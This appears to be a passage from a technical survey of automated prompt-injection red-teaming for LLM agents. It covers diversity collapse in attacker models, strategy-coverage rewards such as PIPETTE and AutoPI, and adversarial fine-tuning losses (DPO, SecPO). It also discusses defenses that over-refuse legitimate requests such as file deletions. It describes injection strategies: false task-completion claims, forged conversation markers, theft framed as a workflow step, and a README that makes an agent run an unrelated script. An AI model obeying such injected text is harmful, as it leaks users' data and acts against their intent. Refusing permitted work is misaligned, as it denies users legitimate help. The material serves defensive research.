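In a multi-turn attack on an agent, the number of model calls grows with both the number of user messages and the number of tool calls after each one. STAC allows up to three messages with up to ten agent steps each, so one case can take 30 model calls even though the history is already written. If X-Teaming's standard 70 turns each led to ten agent steps, a single harmful goal could take 700 calls before any rewriting. The original chat version of X-Teaming typically succeeded in only about four turns, and most successful conversations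 had between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

X-Teaming's optimiser is also designed for one reply per message, whereas an agent may make several tool calls and read their results before it answers. Li, He and colleagues therefore limited the agent to one tool call per user turn when they tested X-Teaming, which may have made the attack look weaker than it could be.

A developer can save most of the cost by testing many defenders on the same written history, but those defenders never had the chance to refuse the earlier steps. Li, He and colleagues argue that this setup is realistic because an attacker with a stolen account or access to stored conversations could forge such a history. The measured success rates may still be too high for an attacker who has to start from an empty conversation.

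### Refusing legitimate requests

A model trained on harmful requests may learn to refuse anything that resembles them, which is called over-refusal. Tool chains make this especially likely, because a harmful request can be word for word the same as a legitimate one. For example, many people ask an assistant to delete old compressed files, and only the history shows when one of the files is the last copy of something important.

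The figures for STAC's defences do not measure how often they refuse legitimate requests, because all 483 cases are attacks. A prompt that made GPT-4.1 refuse every deletion would look like an improvement. In AgentHarm, a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity raised GPT-4o's refusals of jailbroken requests from 13.6 to 89.4 per cent, but that comparison also included only harmful tasks.

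Rahman and colleagues trained chat models on XGuard-Train and tested them on XSTest, a benchmark designed to expose exaggerated caution. The error rate rose from 24.0 to 28.0 per cent for the Llama model and fell from 34.9 to 27.8 per cent for the Qwen model. The score probably combines wrongful refusals with failures to refuse, so it is only a rough measure of overcaution. The Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70 to 63 per cent. It dropped to 33 per cent after training on SafeMTData.

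AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones, which suggests a better safeguard for agents. The two tasks in a pair share a topic and many tools, so an agent cannot do well on both by refusing everything that mentions passports. A developer could build similar pairs from tool chains by keeping the final request the same and changing the history in one version so that a second copy of the document still exists. The defender would be right to delete the compressed files in that version and to stop or ask first in the other.

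## Diversity collapse in generated attacks

Diversity collapse, which papers often call mode collapse, happens when an attacker model converges on a few attack strategies. A strategy is the way an injection redirects the agent, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Because an attacker model can phrase the same strategy in many ways, thousands of successful attacks can all rely on one strategy. This does little harm if the developer only wants to know whether the agent can fail at all, but an agent trained on those attacks may learn to resist that strategy and remain vulnerable to others.

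### Why attackers repeat themselves

The usual training reward treats all successful attacks alike. Suppose an attacker model has two strategies against an email assistant. Whatever the task, claiming that the summary is finished works 40 per cent of the time, and presenting the theft as an item on a to-do list works 30 per cent of the time. Always using the first strategy gives the attacker its highest single-attempt ASR. Attacks that use the second strategy would be useful for training the defender, but each one lowers the attacker's expected reward.

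In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies a strategy's share of the attacker's output by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If the two strategies start level, the share of the first after $n$ updates is

$$\frac{0.4^n}{0.4^n+0.3^n}.$$

The first strategy's share of attacks is 57 per cent after one update and about 95 per cent after ten. As the second strategy becomes rarer, the attacker model also gets fewer chances to improve it.

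PISmith's entropy bonus offers limited protection against diversity collapse because it shrinks as the average reward rises. He and colleagues point out that this reduces exploration as soon as the attacker has found an attack that works.

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) measured how repetitive three earlier attackers were on AgentDojo. They had a language model label the techniques in each successful injection, allowing several labels per injection. The curriculum-trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* claimed authority in over 99 per cent of its successful injections and argued that the agent had an obligation to act in 95 per cent. PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks, used its most common technique in 93 per cent of its successes. AutoDojo used each of five techniques in at least 76 per cent of its successes. Because AutoDojo trains no attacker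 model, its results show that a search optimised only for success can become repetitive too.

A high ASR can hide this problem. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario succeeded in 40 per cent of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, forging the structure of the conversation, it succeeded in 64 per cent, which shows that the unrestricted attacker had underused a weakness it could have exploited.

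### Why rewards for new wording fail

An obvious remedy is to give the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from its others. Wen and colleagues tried this with RL-Hammer. One version of the reward used BLEU, which scores how many word sequences two texts share, and another used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. According to He and colleagues, the attacker kept the same strategy and earned these rewards by changing letter case and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front. If BLEU is case-sensitive, an injection in capitals shares no words with its lower-case original.

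Another weakness of embedding the whole injection is that names, addresses and account numbers strongly affect the result. Two injections that use the same false claim can have very different embeddings if one asks for a bank statement and the other for a calendar entry, and two that use different strategies can have similar embeddings if they target the same bank account.

Rewarding attacks for differing from a long history of earlier ones does not solve the problem either. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a paper on red-teaming chat assistants, reports that existing rewards for differences in meaning encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

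### Do more successful attacks make better training data?

He et al. compared the attack sets of two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, by training agents on them. They ran each attacker for 250 steps against two undefended open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the 560 attacked cases in AgentDyn, and collected its successful injections into a set. They then trained each model on each set, once with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy correct actions, and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal.

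They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks that neither set contained. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers between turns of a conversation. The other two, TAP and genetic search, each make up to about 250 attempts per case. An agent's worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is its highest rate across the three attacks.

| Agent | Attacker | Training cases broken | Attacks collected | Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | Worst-case ASR after supervised fine-tuning |
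|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke about twice as many cases as RL-Hammer and collected two thirds more attacks, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks produced a much less robust agent. The larger set did worse in three of the four settings; the exception was supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. He et al. suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks.

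Only one of the four differences is large. Each test case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is eight cases and the other three are one or two cases each. The paper reports one figure per setting, so it is hard to know how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

The 40 cases are also not a random sample. Running both searches on all 420 cases used for the static tests would have taken up to 209,160 agent runs per defence, so He and colleagues chose from each AgentDojo suite ten cases in which a static attack had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B. They preferred cases in which the agent had still completed the user's task. They describe the resulting ASR as a stress test on vulnerable cases and warn against reading it as an estimate for the full set.

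The searches were fairly weak as well, because models with 4 billion parameters wrote and judged the attacks. Genetic search broke the undefended Llama-8B in only 17.5 per cent of the 40 cases. Some of the trained Llama-8B agents had a higher worst-case ASR than that, though their figure also includes ChatInject. The table therefore provides little evidence of how much training helped Llama-8B against searches.

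The two sets also differ in more than their strategies. Judging by the published batch sizes, RL-Hammer tried about 32,000 injections and PISmith about 16,000, so about 13 per cent of RL-Hammer's attempts on Qwen3-4B succeeded, compared with about 45 per cent of PISmith's. The Qwen3-4B agent trained with reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's set completed 55 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61 per cent for the agent trained on PISmith's. Part of the RL-Hammer-trained agent's apparent robustness may therefore come from being a weaker agent.

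### Rewarding strategies that are missing from the collection

PIPETTE's attacker earns extra reward when it succeeds with a strategy that its earlier attacks do not explain. This requires a measure of novelty that ignores wording and task details, which He and colleagues compute in five steps.

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and lists the strategies in it. For each one, it explains how the text redirects the agent, without mentioning the particular task.
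2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. A procedure called sparse dictionary learning finds 32 basic vectors, the strategy primitives, whose combinations approximate all the explanations.
4. A language model gives each primitive a name and a description, based on the explanations that best reconstruct it. Near-duplicates are merged into one.
5. When a new injection arrives, the system finds the five primitives that best match its explanation. A grader model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack.

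The third step solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1.$$

The columns of $X$ are the explanations, the columns of $D$ are the primitives, and $\Gamma$ gives the amount of each primitive in each explanation. The first term penalises poor approximations. The second, with weight $\alpha$, pushes most entries of $\Gamma$ to zero, so each explanation uses only a few primitives. One primitive in the paper represents pretending that the current task is complete and then resetting the agent's instructions, and another represents presenting the attacker's goal as part of the existing workflow. An injection that does both can be a combination of the two, without needing its own primitive.

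The Explainability Score (ES) is the grader's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over the strategies in the injection. A score of 1 means that known primitives fully explain the attack.

The grader gives each critical component of a strategy a weight of 2 and each minor one a weight of 1, then calculates the share of the total weight that known primitives cover. Suppose a strategy has two critical components and one minor one, and the primitives cover one critical component and the minor one. The coverage is 3/5, which earns a rating of 2, and the grader subtracts a point because the primitives don't cover the other critical component. The final rating of 1 becomes an ES of 0, so the strategy counts as completely new even though known primitives cover most of it.

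The reward for coverage is

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}} = r_{\mathrm{atk}}\,(1-\mathrm{ES}),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, since the collection already explains most of it. A successful attack with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is, so the attacker cannot collect this reward by writing strange text that does not work.

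The attacker still receives the ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight of the coverage reward. PIPETTE converts each reward into an advantage separately before adding them. Suppose all six candidates in a group succeed, and five score 0.9 while one unusual attack scores 0.2. The success reward is the same for all six, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The coverage advantage is about +2.24 for the unusual attack and −0.45 for each of the others, before multiplying by the weight of 0.5. The attacker can therefore keep learning to vary its strategies on cases where every attempt already succeeds.

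The dictionary also has to change during training. If it stayed fixed, the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy for the rest of the run. If it covered only the latest attacks, the attacker could return to old strategies and earn the reward again. He et al. therefore rebuild it every 25 steps, keeping the old explanations and adding new ones only from attacks that score below 0.5. This limit keeps repeated strategies from dominating the dictionary.

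### Coverage and robustness with PIPETTE

The same score can show whether an attacker has collapsed. He et al. built dictionaries from each attacker's successes up to successive points in training, then measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject attacks that the attacker had never seen. RL-Hammer's average score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's score eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B.

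PISmith's decline also reveals a weakness in the measure. PISmith's collection only grew, so it cannot have lost any strategies. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the dictionary, which has room for only 32 primitives. The score therefore depends on how often each strategy occurs as well as on whether it is present.

PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54 per cent of the training cases on Qwen3-4B, collecting 8,299 attacks, and 41.07 per cent on Llama-8B, collecting 2,112. Training on these attacks produced the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. For Qwen3-4B, it was 20.0 per cent after reinforcement learning and 2.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. For Llama-8B, it was 10.0 and 5.0 per cent, respectively.

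The comparison with PISmith on Qwen3-4B is the best evidence that strategy matters. The two attackers broke almost the same number of cases (395 and 385), and PIPETTE collected only 16 per cent more attacks. But reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks led to a worst-case ASR less than half as high as training on PISmith's, a difference that seems too large to come from the extra attacks alone.

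But PIPETTE also attacked 12 cases per step, compared with 4 for the other two methods, so over 250 steps it attacked each case an average of 5.4 times, compared with 1.8 for the others. Attacking each case more often could have helped it find attacks on difficult cases. The paper's ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, covers only the defender's training, so the effect of the coverage reward itself remains uncertain.

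The measures also overlap somewhat, since ChatInject appears in both the coverage test and the robustness test. He and colleagues acknowledge they have not checked the grader against human labels. They do not claim that low coverage is the only reason for the gap between an attacker's success and the resulting agent's robustness.

Damianakis and Psounis cite two other results that support the link. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adding attacks that clustered around two templates to the training data raised the ASR of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 study of jailbreaks, robustness to unseen attacks improved as a training set of fixed size covered more strategies. The fixed size avoids one of the main uncertainties in PIPETTE's comparison, but the jailbreak study concerns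 harmful requests to the model, where refusing is enough.

### Filling a grid or varying the goals

A more direct way to get variety is to reserve places for different kinds of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites, a grid-based genetic search method, to generate prompts that make chat models misbehave. One axis of the grid is the risk category, such as criminal planning, and the other is the attack style.

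In each iteration of the procedure described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the system picks an existing prompt and a cell for a new one. It uses the existing prompt to generate a candidate for that cell, tests the candidate on the target model, and keeps whichever is better, the candidate or the cell's current prompt. An attack on one topic can thus become the starting point for an attack on another.

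The grid preserves variety only in the features the developer chose in advance. A strategy that doesn't match any listed style has no cell of its own, and two prompts in different risk categories can use the same trick. The grid also limits the amount of data, since ten risk categories and ten styles allow at most 100 prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* suggests adding categories or storing several prompts per cell. It also notes that the method takes a lot of computing and is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific behaviour. The latter is a serious drawback for agents, where each attack has to achieve a particular goal with the tools available.

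*RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It generates 20 variations per iteration and keeps every one that scores high enough and differs enough from the others. But it measures difference with BLEU, which compares wording, so several prompts in a cell may still be rewordings of one attack.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first generate a diverse set of instructions for the attacker, each with its own criteria for success. They put the instruction and an example attack in the attacker's prompt and use the criteria as the reward. In one example, the attacker has to write a request that gets an AI to persuade the user to exercise daily. A request that makes the AI do something else does not meet the criteria, so the attacker cannot earn rewards for every instruction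 by pursuing the same goal.

Different goals do not guarantee different strategies, because an attacker can put the same false claim before each goal. RL-Hammer and PISmith seem to have collapsed even with AgentDyn's 28 attacker goals. Beutel and colleagues therefore also reward variety in attack style. According to Damianakis and Psounis, their reward measures style with embeddings, so an attacker might be able to earn it with superficial changes like those RL-Hammer's attacker learned to make.

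### Sweeping through a taxonomy

AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis's search method, works through PIAtlas, a published list of ways to construct an injection. The list has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each class changes a different aspect of the text, such as its apparent source, how easy it is to read, or the reason it gives the agent to comply.

The full search first tries an attack that comes with the benchmark. An attacker model then writes an injection for each sub-technique. When an injection fails, a judge examines the failure so that the attacker model can write up to three new versions. The search stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per case.

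On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, AutoPI's successful attacks covered 31 techniques and 78 sub-techniques, compared with 22 and 48 for the best earlier attacker. But this variety came with a much lower success rate. AutoPI succeeded in 42.9 per cent of cases, while the *Climbing the Hill* attacker succeeded in 87.4 per cent with 100 attempts and covered 21 techniques. When AutoPI used the same 529 attempts to rewrite the benchmark's attack, its success rate rose to 67.0 per cent and its coverage fell to 20 techniques.

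AutoPI's lead in coverage is smaller than it first appears. Attackers with more successes have more chances to cover a technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared samples of 98 successes from each. In these samples, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and *Climbing the Hill* 16.5. AutoPI also has an advantage because it searches the same list that the researchers use to measure coverage. On a separate measure, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another.

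The labels do not depend on what the attacker model was trying to do. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each text, and at least two must agree. Of the labelled successes from AutoPI's sweep, 73 per cent contained the sub-technique that the attacker model had been told to use, so relying on the instructions alone would have mislabelled about a quarter.

A taxonomy misses any strategy it doesn't list, and it is informative only when there are enough successful attacks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, no attacker broke more than 6 of the 97 cases. AutoPI's count of nine techniques against that model, compared with seven for *Climbing the Hill*, comes from a handful of injections.

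The full search was also an inefficient source of training data. It needed about 305,400 agent runs to break about 406 cases, or roughly 750 runs for each attack it kept. A developer could let the search continue after the first success to collect more attacks per case. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on the results, so there is no direct evidence that the variety of AutoPI's attacks produces a more robust agent.

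### Training against many defenders

In early experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that an attacker trained against a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They then trained it against many defenders, including some highly robust to different types of attack. If one defender ignores claims of authority and another ignores false claims that the task is finished, the attacker does better by finding out which one it faces. GPT-Red can do this with its test queries.

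To see whether the attacks were specialised, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others. They conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponents and adapt its strategy to each one.

That is a plausible explanation, but failure to transfer is weak evidence that the strategies differ. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another simply because the other is harder to break. An attack may also use the same strategy everywhere with wording that works on only one model. Labelling the strategies used against each defender would help distinguish these explanations, and so would running the same transfer test on an attacker trained against a single defender.

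Training against many defenders also encourages variety only indirectly. If one strategy works best against all nine defenders, the attacker has no reason to use another. Even if each defender has a different weakness, nine strategies may be enough to get the highest reward. The attacker benefits from new strategies only when the defenders change or the best strategy depends on the task.

Wallace and colleagues report that the finished GPT-Red produces very different attacks even within the same environment. They base this on qualitative inspection, so nobody can directly compare the variety of its attacks with that of PIPETTE's or AutoPI's.

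### What counts as a different attack

The measures can give conflicting results even on simple examples. Suppose the email assistant receives three injections meant to make it send the bank statement. The first is a claim in English that the summary is finished, and the second is the same claim in French. The third, in English, presents sending the statement as an item on the user's to-do list.

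The French email differs most from the first by word overlap. PIPETTE's measure would probably rate it as familiar, because the explanation of how it redirects the agent is the same, and rate the to-do list as more novel if no earlier attack explains it. PIAtlas would count something new in both, since it lists switching language as a technique. An attacker trained against many defenders would have a reason to use French only if French helped against at least one of them.

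The French version of an attack adds little if the agent already resists the attack's claim in both languages, but it may expose a weakness if the agent's earlier training was mostly in English. Damianakis and Psounis found a travel case in which an injection written entirely in French succeeded after the benchmark's standard attack had failed.

PIPETTE and AutoPI also focus on how the attacker writes the injection. They do not reward putting it in a wider range of places, and the benchmark supplies the attacker's goals. A training set could contain every technique in PIAtlas and still teach the agent nothing about attacks in calendar entries if all the examples were in web pages.

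Coverage counts can also overweight rare techniques, because a technique that appears once counts as much as one that appears in every attack. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measure how much the techniques in pairs of successful attacks differ on average, from 0 if they are always the same to 1 if they never overlap. AutoPI scored 0.75, PIMiner 0.60, AutoDojo 0.45 and *Climbing the Hill* 0.33. AutoPI leads partly because its injections have fewer labels each, which makes overlap less likely.

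How often a strategy appears also affects whether the defender learns from it. With the published settings, PIPETTE trains the defender by reinforcement learning on about 1,800 attacked tasks, far fewer than the 8,299 attacks collected on Qwen3-4B. If the system picks attacks at random, a strategy that makes up 0.1 per cent of the collection will appear about twice during training.

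## Turning successful attacks into fine-tuning data

A successful attack gives the developer an example of wrong behaviour. Before training on it, the developer has to decide what the agent should have done and how to adjust its weights. These choices affect how well the trained agent resists new attacks and how much ordinary work it can still do.

### From an attack to a training example

Suppose the stranger's email got the assistant to forward the bank statement. The simplest way to train on this attack is supervised fine-tuning. The developer removes the injection, runs the undefended assistant on the same request and checks that it completes the task. In this clean run, the assistant opens the inbox, adds two meetings to the calendar and writes a summary. The developer then puts the injection back into the inbox and trains the assistant to take the same actions anyway. He and colleagues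 write the loss for one attack as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid H'_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, $H'_t$ is the agent's input at that step, including the injection, and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent being trained. The loss falls as the assistant becomes more likely to add the meetings and write the summary despite the stranger's email.

A preference pair adds an example of what not to do. For the same attacked input, the developer supplies a preferred response $y_w$ (the summary) and a rejected response $y_l$ (forwarding the statement). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one:

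$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right).$$

The attacked input is $x'$, the undefended model is $\pi_0$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to $\pi_0$.

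Meta-SecAlign, the template-trained defence that later attacks broke, uses this loss. Each training case is a short instruction with accompanying data, and a template adds a second instruction to the data. The undefended model writes both responses, so no human has to. It produces the preferred response when the data is clean, and the rejected response when it receives the second instruction as if the user had asked for it. The pair is valid even if the injection would have failed.

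With reinforcement learning, the developer supplies no response at all. The agent attempts the attacked task several times, and each attempt earns

$$r = u\,(1-v),$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and $v$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's goal. The reward is therefore 1 only if the assistant writes the summary and keeps the bank statement private. On a clean task the reward is simply $u$.

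Suppose the assistant makes eight attempts. In three it does everything right, in two it completes the summary but also forwards the statement, and in three it stops without doing either. Under the GRPO rule that the attacker models use, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five about −0.77, so the update penalises stopping early as much as forwarding the statement.

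### Why DPO favours an insecure model

Developers use DPO partly because it limits how far a model drifts from its starting point, which helps it keep its abilities. Under certain assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x',y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The first term rewards secure responses. The second grows as the model's responses to attacked inputs move away from those of the undefended model. Chen and colleagues point out that the undefended model is a poor reference for security training. On an attacked email, it tends to forward the bank statement, so the second term penalises the change the developer wants.

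Their alternative, Secure Preference Optimization (SecPO), starts by describing an ideal model. It should respond to an attacked input exactly as it would if somebody had removed the injection. On clean inputs it should respond exactly as the undefended model does. Together, these two requirements give

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x')=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the clean version of $x'$. Nobody has such a model, but the developer can still find out what it would do with any training example. The developer made $x'$ by adding an injection to $x$, so it is enough to run the undefended model on $x$. SecPO uses those probabilities in place of DPO's reference:

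$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SecPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The only difference from DPO is that the two denominators contain $x$ instead of $x'$. The model needs a clean copy for comparison only during training, and none is available after deployment.

### Which examples get more weight

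For any single example, the DPO and SecPO gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. The ratio of the SecPO gradient to the DPO gradient is

$$\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{m-\beta\Delta}}.$$

Here $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and $\Delta$ is the preference shift, which measures how far the injection moves the undefended model from the preferred response towards the rejected one. At the start of training, the model is identical to the undefended one, so $m$ is 0 and the ratio is $2/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is about 2 for a preference shift of 50 and 1 for an injection that causes no shift.

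The factor of 2 grows during training. Suppose the undefended assistant gives the summary a log-probability 30 higher than forwarding the statement when the inbox is clean, and 20 lower when it contains the injection. The preference shift is then 50. The table shows how strongly each loss still trains the assistant on this example as it improves, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Assistant's preference on the attacked inbox | DPO | SecPO | Ratio |
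|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding ahead by 20 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Both equal | 0.12 | 0.95 | 8 |
| Summary ahead by 30 (same as without the attack) | 0.007 | 0.50 | 75 |

DPO measures progress from the insecure starting model. By the time the assistant is equally likely to write the summary or carry out the theft, DPO's loss counts the example as largely learned, and the training signal has almost disappeared. SecPO compares the assistant with its own behaviour on the clean inbox, so its training signal is still strong at that point.

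SecPO gives extra weight to the injections that most change the undefended model's behaviour. A higher learning rate would not do this, because it would enlarge every example's gradient equally. Chen and colleagues observed larger ratios for injections that ask for one specific output than for open-ended ones.

Training two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same template attacks in the same order lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO. At either value the model will practically never produce that exact text, so attack tests are better evidence of a security gain than the gap between the two values. The formal link between SecPO's loss and the ideal model depends on an assumption about how preference labels arise that the fixed labels in the training set may not meet.

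### Attacking the model as it trains

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was that its training attacks came from templates. Chen and colleagues kept its 19,157 training cases but strengthened each injection with a PAIR search against the current version of the model. Eight parallel searches share 240 attempts per example, starting from templates such as claims of authority, corrections to the task and role play. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the injection presents a word puzzle as a required final check.

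In the 18-hour training run for Llama-3.1-8B, eight H200 GPUs trained the model and another eight ran it while it was being attacked. One pass through the data took about 75 updates of 256 examples each. After roughly the thirtieth update, the search rarely found an injection that worked on the SecPO model, so much of the later training used failed attacks. A model trained using DPO with the same search budget remained clearly easier to attack.

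They also tried generating attacks during training by optimising numerical embeddings directly, which takes less compute than searching for text. This did not improve on plain templates in any of six configurations. In the worst case, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from about 47 to 26 per cent.

### The loss compared with the attacks

The next table separates the effect of the stronger attacks from that of the new loss. It gives attack success rates on SEP, the benchmark of short instructions, with up to 800 attempts for genetic search and TAP and 10 for PISmith. None of these three attack methods was used in training. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was trained on attacks that the search had already found for Llama.

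| Model | Test attack | DPO, template attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | DPO, searched attacks | SecPO, searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

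Stronger training attacks and the new loss both helped in every row. On Llama, most of the improvement came from the stronger attacks. On Qwen, against genetic search, the loss helped more, perhaps because the stored attacks suited Llama better.

The table has no results for SecPO with template attacks, so we cannot tell from it how well the loss would work without the resource-intensive search. Chen and colleagues tested that combination on Qwen, but only against static attacks. The attack success rate fell from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent on AgentDojo and from 4.8 to 1.1 per cent on AgentDyn, but the starting rates were already low and static attacks do not adapt to the defence.

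With both losses, average scores on six benchmarks of general ability stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended model's. One exception is AlpacaEval2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Llama's win rate fell from 23.7 per cent to 19.4 per cent after DPO training on searched attacks, but stayed at 23.7 per cent after SecPO.

### From short instructions to agents

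SecPO's training data consists of short requests with some text attached. It contains no agent runs, so the model never calls a tool or reads a tool result in training. The model does learn that untrusted text arrives in a specially marked part of the input, which is also where the software around the agent places tool results.

With up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, genetic search broke the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B in 7 cases (8.8 per cent) and Meta-SecAlign in 63 (78.8 per cent). It broke the undefended model in 65, so Meta-SecAlign stopped almost none of these attacks, though it made them slower to find. With only 80 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for SecPO runs from 3.6 to 17.2 per cent, so its result is too close to the 11.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model, to rank the two.

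The 8.8 per cent figure reflects the combined effect of SecPO and searched attacks. Chen and colleagues did not run the 800-attempt test on a model trained with DPO on the searched attacks, so SecPO's own contribution on AgentDojo is unknown. Every model in this test also used an AgentDojo defence that repeats the user's request, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off.

The 1,838 indirect attacks from DTaP-Bench do not adapt, but they cover many more services. They succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time against SecPO, 45.9 per cent against Meta-SecAlign and 50.8 per cent against the undefended model. SecPO also resisted most injections that were close to the user's own task, such as a request for a false diagnosis during a diagnosis. On 481 such cases, the attack success rate was 12.3 per cent for SecPO and 55.1 per cent for Meta-SecAlign.

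The training also protected against attacks in images, although all the training attacks were text. An attack that writes instructions onto a picture and revises them up to 1,600 times never succeeded against the SecPO model on any of three attacker goals, but it succeeded 77 to 100 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

Chen and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's goal as a step the user's task required. In one case, the user wanted to repair a Python installation, and a project's README file listed an unrelated script as necessary for the tests to pass. The agent repaired the installation but also wrote and ran the script. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. The training set contains injections of this kind, such as the word puzzle after the prime-number program, so training on a strategy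 did not remove the weakness everywhere.

### Reusing stored attacks

The search produced 19,157 strengthened injections, which other developers can train on without running their own search. Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, inserting the injections found for Llama into Qwen's inputs and using Qwen's own answers as the preferred and rejected responses. Training took 56 GPU-hours (7 hours on 8 H200 GPUs), compared with 288 GPU-hours for the much smaller Llama model, including its search.

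This transfer works even though attack strings often fail when moved from one model to another, because a stored injection can be useful for training without breaking the new model. The correct answer in a preference pair is the same whether or not the attack works. SecPO also gives less weight to weaker attacks. An injection that does not shift the new model's preference starts with about half the weight of one that shifts it a lot.

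The best evidence for the stored attacks comes from SecOPD, a separate training method in which the model responds to attacked inputs and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns when it sees the clean version. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with this method twice, changing only the injections. Genetic search succeeded on 86.7 per cent of SEP cases against the model trained on the original, weaker injections, and on 34.4 per cent against the model trained on the stored ones. On DTaP-Bench, the attack success rate fell from 48.4 to 15.5 per cent. The number of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed changed by one out of 97.

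A stored set is limited because it contains no injections aimed at weaknesses that are specific to the new model or that appear during its training. This may partly explain the 60.9 per cent success rate of genetic search on the DPO-trained Qwen.

### Losing the ability to do ordinary work

Agents trained on attacks can become less useful even when their scores on general benchmarks stay the same. He et al. trained two small models on attacks from three attacker models, then measured their benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They also found that a larger attack set did not always produce a more robust agent.

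| Agent | Attack set | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
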